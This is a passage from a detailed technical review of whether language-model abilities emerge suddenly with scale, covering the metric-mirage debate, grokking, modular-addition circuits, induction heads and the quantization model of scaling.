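Here *x* is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, *k* sets the steepness and *m* is the value of *x* at which the score reaches 50%. A curve through the scores of the two largest models, 8% and 80%, has *k* = 3.4 and *m* = 23.1. It reaches 50% at about 68 billion parameters, but the GPT-3 family has no model of that size. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model it gives 3%, while Brown and colleagues measured 1%. A smooth curve therefore comes close to all three scores, though the fit is imperfect.

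*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) tests this idea with many more models, on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. With the gaps filled in, the scores followed smooth S-shaped curves. This casts doubt on a sudden break, but the scores still rose steeply over a fairly narrow range.

Developers also usually train only one model of each size, as Zhao and colleagues point out. With one run per size, a reader of the plot cannot tell an effect of size from a lucky or unlucky random seed.

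#### Thresholds that moved

The threshold for a task differs between model families. On BIG-bench's arithmetic task, GPT-3 rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs and LaMDA at about 10²³. On MMLU, Chinchilla did well with a quarter of Gopher's parameters but similar compute, because DeepMind trained it on about four times as much text. A threshold measured in parameters can therefore be misleading if developers also change the amount of training data.

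Training compute does not fully predict which models have an ability either. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model did not, though both had more parameters and used more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from training text with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and from splitting numbers into single digits. They could not tell which of these mattered because nobody had trained models that differed in only one respect.

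Some thresholds fell soon after researchers found them. Training on instructions at first seemed to work only in models with 68 billion parameters or more, but another group got a similar effect with 11 billion, using a different architecture. Wei and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming that any ability requires a specific scale. Their table is best read as a record of which models had which abilities by 2022.

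#### The authors' caveats about scoring

Wei and colleagues also considered whether the scoring method could produce the jumps. Exact-match scoring, for example, can make steady progress on long answers look sudden. They therefore measured the loss of LaMDA models on the correct answers to six emergent BIG-bench tasks. In models with up to 27 billion parameters, the loss was already falling, so the smaller models were improving even while their scores were still close to chance.

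They still thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation. Three tasks showed the same jump under measures that give partial credit. Many other emergent tasks were multiple-choice, with no long answer to get slightly wrong. On three tasks with written answers, the loss began to fall faster at about the model size where scores rose. On three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers began to separate only at a certain model size, as accuracy rose.

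The falling loss weakens one step in Wei and colleagues' argument. They concluded from the definition of an emergent ability that nobody could predict one by extrapolating from smaller models. That is true of a score that stays at chance, but another measurement on the same small models may already be changing. They had found that the loss was changing, although they could not use it to work out where the scores would start to rise.

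## The 2023 argument that sudden jumps come from the scoring

In 2022, Wei and colleagues noticed that a language model could improve at a task while its score stayed near chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), at Stanford University, built this observation into an argument against emergent abilities in the narrow sense. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, they proposed that larger models get steadily better at predicting each token of an answer, and that the scoring makes this progress look like a jump. They accepted that large models can do things that small ones can't, but questioned whether abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably.

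### From one token to a whole answer

Suppose the correct answer to a question has *L* tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*. If its mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that the whole answer is right is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times:

exact-match accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

Token edit distance scores the same answer differently. It counts the tokens that someone would have to change, add or delete to correct it. If the model writes the right number of tokens and its only errors are wrong ones, the average is:

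token edit distance ≈ *L* × (1 − *p*)

The table applies both formulas to an answer of five tokens.

| Chance that each token is right | Exact-match accuracy | Token edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

The model gets one more token right on average when *p* rises from 50% to 70%, and one more again when *p* rises from 70% to 90%. Exact match rises by 14 percentage points the first time and 42 the second.

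Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that mistakes are not independent. When a model adds two numbers, for example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. The distortion shrinks when mistakes cluster in this way. If a model got either every token right or every token wrong in each answer, exact-match accuracy would equal the per-token accuracy, *p*.

To bring in model size, they assumed that the loss on each token follows a power law, (*c*/*N*)^*a*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* and *a* are positive constants. The probability of a correct token is *e* to the power of minus the loss, so:

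exact-match accuracy ≈ *e*^(−*L*(*c*/*N*)^*a*)

When *N* is on a logarithmic axis, a longer answer moves this curve to the right without making it steeper. A model needs *L*^(1/*a*) times as many parameters to reach the same accuracy on *L*-token answers as on one-token answers. If *a* is 1, five-token answers require five times as many parameters. The formula therefore explains why scores stay close to zero over a wide range of sizes. How quickly they climb afterwards depends on *a*, which sets how fast the loss falls.

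### Test sets too small to detect low scores

A small test set can make low accuracy look like zero. If a model gets each token right 30% of the time, it answers about one five-token question in 400 correctly. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 78% chance of getting none right, which would make it look on a plot as if it can't do the task. On 10,000 questions, it would get about 24 right.

Schaeffer and colleagues considered small test sets a secondary cause of apparent jumps. Small test sets affect exact match more than edit distance, because a weak model gets so few long answers exactly right that its measured accuracy may be zero. They also listed the shortage of large models as a cause.

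### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored again

To test the argument, the researchers collected answers from the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt.

Accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump under exact match. When the researchers scored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model beat chance under exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*^*L* predicts.

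Berti and colleagues doubt that edit distance measures skill at arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but misses by 7,000. This is a fair criticism of edit distance as a grade, but Schaeffer and colleagues used edit distance to test whether accuracy on single tokens improves steadily, and it is suited to that. Berti and colleagues also object that the plots with extra test data use a logarithmic scale for accuracy, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. That rise is real, although the formula predicts a smooth curve on such a scale.

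The formula can also be checked against the GPT-3 results that Brown and colleagues published in 2020. It predicts that −ln(accuracy) should follow a power law in model size, whatever the length of the answer. On three-digit addition, a power law fitted through the scores of the two largest models gives 0.9% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which scored 1%. This is a closer fit than the S-shaped curve in the previous section.

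Two-digit addition fits much less well. Accuracy was 5% at 1.3 billion parameters, 12% at 6.7 billion and 56% at 13 billion. The first increase in size, about fivefold, divided −ln(accuracy) by only 1.4, while the second, about twofold, divided it by 3.7. A single power law can't produce both changes, so exact match does not explain all of the rise. The loss might still have fallen smoothly along a curve of another shape, and with one training run per size, luck might have played a part. Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models but not the one with 13 billion parameters, so they had no data from the range in which accuracy on these sums rose fastest.

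### Which measures showed jumps on BIG-bench

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the other models with reported jumps, so they used published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that if the jumps reflected real changes in the models, the jumps should appear under any reasonable measure. For each combination of task, measure and model family, they calculated "breakthroughness", a score for how sharply performance rises with model size. Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred measures, at most five showed possible jumps.

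They also used a list of jumps that Wei had identified by hand. These jumps occurred under only four measures, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use each measure, because a widely used measure will show more jumps than a rarely used one. The stronger evidence is that BIG-bench often scores the same task in several ways, and most of the measures showed no jumps. This result still depends on the breakthroughness cutoff of 100, and Berti and colleagues would also take values between 20 and 100 seriously.

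Some jumps could also be flukes. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 possible combinations, though they put the number at about a million. With so many combinations, a few would probably look like jumps by chance.

In one reply to the scoring argument, Wei and colleagues had pointed to three tasks with written answers that still showed jumps under BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, all of which give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU and ROUGE scores can themselves change abruptly. BLEU, for example, multiplies scores for matching runs of one, two, three and four words. A three-word answer that matches the target perfectly can score zero because it contains no run of four words. A measure can therefore give partial credit and still exaggerate a small improvement.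 Schaeffer and colleagues did not examine BLEURT in the same way, so they answered only part of the objection.

### Jumps made on purpose in image networks

If scoring can create jumps, changing the scoring should produce them in networks that had never seemed to have any. Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps this way in three kinds of image network.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports an experiment in which researchers trained small autoencoders to rebuild everyday photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then invented a score that counted only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, this score stayed near zero in small networks and rose sharply in larger ones.

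In the second experiment, transformers classified handwritten characters from many alphabets, and their accuracy on single characters rose gradually with network size. When the scoring required a network to classify several characters in a row correctly, the scores jumped instead. The researchers did the same with convolutional networks that read handwritten digits.

These experiments prove that scoring alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced the jumps in language models. Those jumps might have more than one cause.

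Schaeffer and colleagues made their conclusion more cautious between drafts. In a May 2023 preprint, they called the choice of measure "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the final version, published at the NeurIPS conference later that year, they called it "possibly responsible for some" of them. They added that they were not ruling out emergent abilities in language models, and that some might appear abruptly because the loss stops following a single power law.

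### Multiple-choice tests

Many of the jumps that Wei and colleagues collected were on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is often a single letter. The first part of the argument doesn't apply to single-letter answers, because *L* is 1 and *p*^*L* equals *p*.

Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice grades are discontinuous. On a question with two options, a model's probability for the correct one might rise from 45% to 55%, which would change its grade from 0 to 1. This explains a jump on one question more easily than a jump on a whole test. Questions differ in difficulty, so if models improve steadily with size, they should pass 50% on different questions at different sizes, and the average grade should rise gradually. The average jumps only if models pass 50% on many questions at about the same size.

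Schaeffer and colleagues therefore rescored Google's LaMDA models on four multiple-choice tasks using the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. The jumps disappeared, though Berti and colleagues note that one of the four tasks had shown no jump under the original measure either.

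This result is weaker than it looks, as Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, explained. Imagine a test with four options per question in which each letter is correct equally often. A model that always gives "A" a probability of 100% has a Brier score of 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores

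(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

The second model's score is much better, but neither model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A falling Brier score may therefore show only that a model has become less confident in its guesses. Du and colleagues calculated the score for guessing on the four LaMDA tasks, assuming that the published scores were divided by the number of options. Only the largest model scored better than that. If they are right, the smooth Brier curves are compatible with only the largest model having the ability.

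They made a similar objection to using the loss on the correct option alone. If the loss on the wrong options falls with it, the model is not getting better at choosing between them. For a multiple-choice test, a continuous measure is informative only if it captures the difference between right and wrong options.

### Thresholds in the training loss

Du and colleagues also looked for jumps in three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, that they had trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved copies of each model throughout training, tested them on 12 sets of questions, and plotted the scores against pre-training loss instead of model size.

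On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved steadily from the beginning. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and translated Chinese versions of GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems. The question format can't be the whole reason, since scores on a reading test in the same multiple-choice format as MMLU improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspected that the four sets were simply harder.

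Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did about as well as a larger one with the same loss. The researchers trained another 28 models, from 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on different amounts of text and found the same pattern. They therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

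The thresholds on MMLU and C-Eval remained when Du and colleagues used two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only to 0.75, which a model can reach without knowing any answers. This is good evidence that exact match and multiple-choice grades are not the only reason scores stay flat. Du and colleagues applied the continuous measures only to the two exams, so the evidence does not extend to the word problems.

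Scores began to rise at the threshold and then climbed gradually as the loss fell. Extrapolating from the flat scores before the threshold would still fail to predict this rise, but the rise does not mean that the ability arrives all at once.

A threshold in the loss implies a threshold in model size if the amount of training text is fixed. For that case, Du and colleagues used a scaling law with a constant term:

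*L* = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^*α*

Here *L* is the loss rather than the length of an answer, *L*∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and *N*₀ and *α* are fitted constants. If an ability appears when the loss reaches *η*, it appears at this number of parameters:

*N* = *N*₀ × (*η* − *L*∞)^(−1/*α*)

Small differences in the threshold *η* make large differences in *N*. If *L*∞ is 1.7 and *α* is 0.3, a threshold of 2.2 corresponds to about 10 × *N*₀ parameters, and a threshold of 2.1 to about 21 × *N*₀. A forecaster who misjudged the threshold by 0.1 would therefore be wrong about the necessary size by a factor of about two.

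The 2.2 figure applies only to this training text and this way of splitting text into tokens. Equal loss also does not always mean equal ability. Berti and colleagues cite Elhady and colleagues (2025), who found two models that predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do after a shift in the data.

Berti and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Models went abruptly from learning few of the biographical facts to learning many, both as model size increased and as the share of biographies increased. Both transitions appeared in the loss on held-out text, which is a continuous measure. A later section describes identical training runs that split into successes and failures, also under a continuous measure.

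Wei pointed to tasks on which performance falls over several model sizes before it rises, a pattern the formula can't produce. If *p* increases steadily, *p*^*L* increases too, so exact match could delay an improvement but not turn it into a decline.

### Tasks that need every step right

Even when scoring by exact match does cause a jump, exact match may be the measure that matters, as Wei argued in reply to Schaeffer and colleagues. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 doesn't help them, even though it is closer to 38 than −2.591 is.

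The computer scientist Boaz Barak developed the idea in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a December 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory. He compared a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to near certainty over a short period. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the athlete has to clear a hurdle.

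Barak argued that many real tasks are like the hurdle, especially ones that involve reasoning. One mistake in a long solution can make the later steps wrong, so a model has to get every step right. With 20 steps, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time completes 12% of its solutions without error. At 99% per step, it completes 82%. The formula is the same *p*^*L*, but here the task itself requires every step to be right.

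Barak therefore did not think that all emergent abilities were a mirage. For a user, or for someone worried about misuse, the difference between 12% and 82% is a real change in what the model can do. But Barak largely agreed with Schaeffer and colleagues' claim about the cause of such a change. The chance of success can rise quickly without an equally quick change inside the model.

Exact match is less clearly the right choice when partial success has value. A translation with one clumsy word is still useful, and a person can correct a program with one faulty line. Some models can also check their work and try again. A wrong step then need not ruin the answer, so *p*^*L* underestimates how often they succeed.

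### In-context learning as the explanation

Other critics accepted the jumps but disputed which abilities had improved. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2023) asked whether models had gained many separate abilities or had only become better at using the examples in a prompt.

According to Berti and colleagues, the experiments covered 22 tasks and four model families, GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of Hindu mythology, which depends on memory, and a test of the grammar of invented words. Wei and colleagues had listed the grammar task among those that improved smoothly, so only the mythology task was an exception among the abilities they called emergent. Lu and colleagues concluded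 that in-context learning accounts for most reported cases. In their view, further training on instructions improves performance without giving models a real ability to reason.

If this is right, the long lists of emergent abilities count one ability, in-context learning, many times. That ability would still be untargeted, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, not to learn from examples in a prompt. The explanation also leaves open why in-context learning improves with size, and whether it improves gradually.

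The experiments may also understate what the models could do, because a model that fails without examples may have the ability but have misunderstood the task. Berti and colleagues doubt that the findings apply to newer models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which do well on hard reasoning tests. But their developers used reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, so the models' scores don't show what text prediction alone would have produced.

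### A stricter standard for emergence

Krakauer and colleagues objected to both sides of the dispute over jumps. They argue that emergence depends on how a system is organised, and that no plot of scores, smooth or abrupt, can establish it. They compare a sudden jump to a computer program that doesn't run until someone adds its last control loop. The program's performance goes from nothing to perfect, but nobody would call that change emergence.

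They list five conditions and apply the word when at least some of them hold:

- Adding more parts gives the system a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- The system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, and the new state has a new description.
- The system compresses what it has learned and uses the compressed form.
- It develops a new set of basic elements for representing regularities.
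- What it learns on one task helps with different ones.

For a language model, this means finding a mechanism inside the network that explains the ability and is simpler than the network's billions of weights. This standard is demanding because a model absorbs so much from its training text. Complicated patterns in a fluid arise from simple molecules that follow simple rules, but much of a language model's complexity may have come from the text, and training may have in effect programmed the ability piece by piece.

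Krakauer and colleagues also question the comparison with water freezing, because temperature is a single quantity, whereas a model's "scale" combines its parameters with a large and varied body of text. They discuss three kinds of emergence claim, which concern sudden jumps, abilities that nobody trained for, and internal models of the world, and they consider the evidence for all three incomplete.

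Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and turn it into three tests. Researchers should ask whether a simple circuit in the network tracks the ability, whether changing the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit explains the behaviour without reference to the individual weights. They say most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested this way.

The standard's advantage is that a change of scoring can't overturn the result. But an ability couldn't be called "emergent" until someone found its mechanism, even though researchers can determine whether GPT-3 can add, and whether anyone trained it to, without looking inside the network.

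### Sharpness, intention and prediction

The scoring argument is strongest for tests that require an exact match on an answer of several tokens. On these tests, a steadily improving model's scores would stay flat for a long stretch and then rise, so a plot with this shape is not by itself evidence that the model changed abruptly. The argument is weaker for multiple-choice tests, and the results of Du and colleagues and of Gu and colleagues count against extending it to every case.

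Results from thousands of models also suggest that sharp jumps are uncommon on widely used tests. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the 12 tests showed a sharp transition as models got larger, although some scores levelled off or fell among the largest models. However, pooling so many models could hide a jump that happens at different sizes in different model families.

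The argument about scoring doesn't address whether a model was trained for an ability. Quanta Magazine reported that nobody in the dispute denied that large models can do tasks they weren't trained for.

The implications for forecasting are less settled. To predict how a model will improve, Schaeffer and colleagues recommended continuous measures, or much larger test sets if the scoring uses exact match. A forecaster could also use their formula by measuring *p* in small models, extrapolating it to a larger one, and calculating *p*^*L*. But small errors in *p* grow quickly with the number of steps. If *p* is forecast to be between 90% and 95%, the success rate on a 20-step task could be anywhere from 12% to 36%.

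Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities were still unpredictable in one sense, because the paper did not explain how to predict which measures would show a jump, or when. Wei agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict exact-match scores, but by 2023 had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

Barak identified a more basic difficulty, which is that nobody knows the steps of many real tasks until someone has solved them, whereas addition can be broken down digit by digit. A developer might therefore predict a new model's loss precisely without knowing which tasks it will be able to do that a model trained with a tenth of the compute could not.

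## What changes inside a network when an ability appears

Test scores show that a network has gained an ability, but not how it did so. Starting in 2022, researchers saved copies of networks throughout training and looked for what had changed inside them when a score rose. Others worked out mathematically how sudden gains in individual skills could add up to a smoothly falling loss. Most of this work concerns jumps during the training of one network, whereas the plots of 2022 compared finished models of different sizes.

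### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of equations, including addition and division modulo 97. Here numbers go back to zero at 97, much as hours do on a clock, so 90 + 10 = 3. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on part of a table and tested it on the rest.

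The network trained on half of the equations in the division table and got almost all of them right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little ability on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to get nearly all of those right. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The delay before generalisation grew quickly as the training set shrank. On a table of permutations, when the network trained on 25 to 30% of the equations, removing another 1% of them added 40 to 50% to the typical time to generalise. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training equations and the held-out equations rose closer together. No network generalised on the operation *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table to train on.

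Weight decay helped more than any other change the team tried. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which favours solutions with small weights. Networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as many examples as those trained with most of the alternatives.

Researchers trained these networks directly on modular arithmetic, so the ability was targeted. Grokking is still relevant to untargeted abilities because it shows that a network can keep changing in important ways long after its training score stops improving. The networks are also small enough for researchers to analyze part by part.

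### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those pairs right, and after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

The network represents numbers as positions on a circle. In the simplest version, the numbers from 0 to 112 go once round the circle, about 3.19° apart. The sum 100 + 50 is 150, which falls at the same position as 37 because the numbers repeat after 113 steps.

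1. The network turns each number into an angle, which it stores as a cosine and a sine. The angle is 318.6° for 100 and 159.3° for 50.
2. It adds the angles. Its attention heads and neurons do this by multiplying cosines and sines:

   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Here *a* and *b* are the two numbers and *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The sum is 477.9°, the same direction as 117.9°.
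3. For every possible answer *c*, the network calculates cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This is 1 if *c* lies in exactly that direction and lower otherwise. The angle for 37 is 117.9°, so 37 scores 1.
4. It repeats the calculation with several values of *w*, adds up the scores and favours the answer with the highest total.

The last step is necessary because one circle separates neighbouring answers poorly. In the example, 38 scores 0.998, almost as much as 37. The trained network used five circles, on which the numbers go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. On the first, the numbers 8 away from 37 have the closest scores to it, and 45 scores 0.998. But 45 scores much lower on some of the other circles. If all five count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

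Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, and removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%.

They then used the five frequencies to follow the algorithm's progress through training. During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs without using the frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 epochs, it gradually built the rotation algorithm. Keeping only the five frequencies improved its answers, and removing them made its answers to the training pairs worse. The ordinary test loss stayed flat during this period and fell suddenly only after epoch 9,400, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution.

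The visible jump therefore came at the end of a long, gradual change. The researchers could measure it only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network would use. They had no general way to predict when the jump would come, and their measures apply only to this kind of task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that even for modular addition, networks can learn different circuits if the training settings change.

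### The length of the delay, and grokking in language models

In March 2026, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* still described the length of the delay as unresolved. The role of weight decay is also unclear. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or another method of discouraging memorisation, but Power and colleagues' most dramatic example used no weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) shows mathematically that whether a simple model groks without weight decay depends on the starting weights, the strength of the pattern and the amount of data.

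*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats the delay in grokking as a race between memorising and generalising, and tests whether their speeds predict which network sizes will grok. As predicted, the range of sizes that consistently grokked narrowed as the modulus grew. For moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no size tested showed the delay in all ten of its runs.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. They attribute the delay in doing well on new data to the overall size of the weights. A network can fit its training data perfectly with large weights, but it does well on new data only when the overall size of its weights falls within a narrower range. On this view, a long delay results from particular training conditions, so grokking on one task gives little reason to expect it on another.

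The idea is harder to apply to language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that they usually read each text only about once, so they never master the whole training set and then keep rereading it. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues therefore tracked when models had met the phrases that carry a grammatical contrast, and when they could judge the contrast in general. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), they report that the general ability came later for all five grammatical phenomena they describe. The delay resembles grokking, but it doesn't show that memorised solutions were hiding a finished circuit, as they were in modular addition.

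### How two attention heads continue a pattern

The best-studied circuit in language models is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, examined how it forms in 34 transformers, most of them small. Suppose a text mentions "Ana Ruiz" and later reaches "Ana" again. If each name is one token, two attention heads together predict "Ruiz":

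1. At the position of "Ruiz", a head in an earlier layer copies in information about the token before it, "Ana".
2. When the text reaches the second "Ana", a head in a later layer looks for positions that hold the information "the token before me was Ana". It finds "Ruiz".
3. That second head, the induction head, copies "Ruiz" towards the output and raises its probability as the next token.

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training. The steps require at least two layers in a standard transformer, because the second head uses information that the first head has moved.

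Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. A larger difference means the model gains more from the additional text. In every model with at least two layers, the difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a bump there. Because the measure is a difference between losses, exact-match scoring can't have caused the jump.

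The change made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the change, models were worse at predicting "Potter" because they predicted "Dursley" again.

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, the team made them easier to form. An attention head selects positions by their keys, and the team let each head mix in the key of the position before:

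new *k*ⱼ = *s* × *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) × *k*ⱼ₋₁

Here *k*ⱼ is the key at position *j*, and *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The mixture supplies information about the previous token directly, so a single layer is enough. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they barely did without it, and deeper models developed it earlier.

Olsson and colleagues also switched off heads in small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. They did not run this test on large models, and for some of those they had only 15 saved copies from the whole of training. They rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as only correlational. Some induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model also matched words across languages or continued more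 abstract patterns, but these were a few hand-picked examples. Models may instead learn at this point to make layers work together, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at the same time.

### Later tests of induction heads

Experiments since 2025 support the idea that induction heads help models copy, but cast doubt on whether they help models learn tasks from examples. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching them off reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial sequence task. A 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), switching off the single strongest induction head clearly affected copying in three small models but had weak or no effect in the GPT-2 family. Switching off the block of ordinary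 neurons in the same layer often had an equal or larger effect.

Few-shot prompting seems to depend more on other heads than on induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that it depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples demonstrate. Few of these heads were also induction heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found heads that copy the meaning of whole words and are responsible for word-by-word translation. When the researchers switched off the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

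These experiments switch off heads in a finished model, so they cannot show whether the model needed those heads to develop other abilities. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by changing the training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model in the usual way and another with the loss left out for every token it could have predicted by copying an earlier pair of tokens, which was 31.7% of all tokens.

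The second model became much worse at repeating random sequences, and its training did not show the usual sudden change. When the researchers instead ignored the same number of tokens at random, copying barely got worse. They then tested both models on 34 tasks in which the models had to produce the answers themselves, such as naming a country's capital after five examples.

| Prompt | Ordinary training | Training that discouraged copying |
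|---|---|---|
| Any examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| No example contains the correct answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Both models began to learn these tasks at about the same time, so the sudden formation of strong induction heads does not seem necessary for learning from examples. The second model still developed some weak induction heads, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn from examples without any. Most of the results come from one run of each kind, though a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

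### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for when induction heads begin to form:

tokens = *e*^13.26 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

*B* is the number of texts the model processes before each update of its parameters, and *C* is the length of each text in tokens. The formula gives about 46 million training tokens for 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, and about 820 million for 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens. The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Repeating some of the runs with two more random seeds made little difference.

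The researchers fitted the formula to existing runs, and it does not explain why the exponents have the values they do. When the team made repeated pairs of words rarer in the training text, the induction heads became weaker, and with very short texts they never formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives the timing mathematically for a simplified transformer and task. In that setting, the waiting time grows with the square of the text length, but in Aoyama and colleagues' runs, induction heads formed after fewer updates when the texts were longer. Real texts and the artificial task may differ too much for one law to cover both.

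Model size had no significant effect on when induction heads formed, so they poorly explain the 2022 plots. Even the smallest GPT-3 model trained far past the point where these heads normally appear, yet it could hardly add.

### Many small skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation that does involve model size. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If these frequencies follow a power law, so does the average loss.

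Let *p*ₖ be the share of predictions that need the *k*-th most common skill, and let each prediction need only one skill. The power law is:

*p*ₖ = *k*^(−(*α* + 1)) / *ζ*(*α* + 1)

The constant *α* sets how quickly skills become rare, and *ζ*(*α* + 1) is the number that makes all the shares add up to 1. If the loss on a prediction is *b* before the model learns the skill it needs and *a* afterwards, a model with the first *n* skills has an average loss of

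*L*ₙ ≈ *a* + (*b* − *a*) × *n*^(−*α*) / (*α* × *ζ*(*α* + 1))

In a small example, *α* is 1, so the shares are 0.608/*k*², and learning a skill lowers the loss from 2 to 1. The table uses exact sums of the shares instead of the approximation.

| Skills learned | Share of predictions that need the newest skill | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 1.392 |
| 2 | 15.2% | 1.240 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 1.135 |
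| 8 | 0.95% | 1.071 |
| 16 | 0.24% | 1.037 |

Each time the number of skills the model has learned doubles, the gap between its overall loss and 1 roughly halves. The overall loss falls smoothly, but on predictions that need the sixteenth skill, the loss stays at 2 until the model learns that skill, then drops straight to 1.

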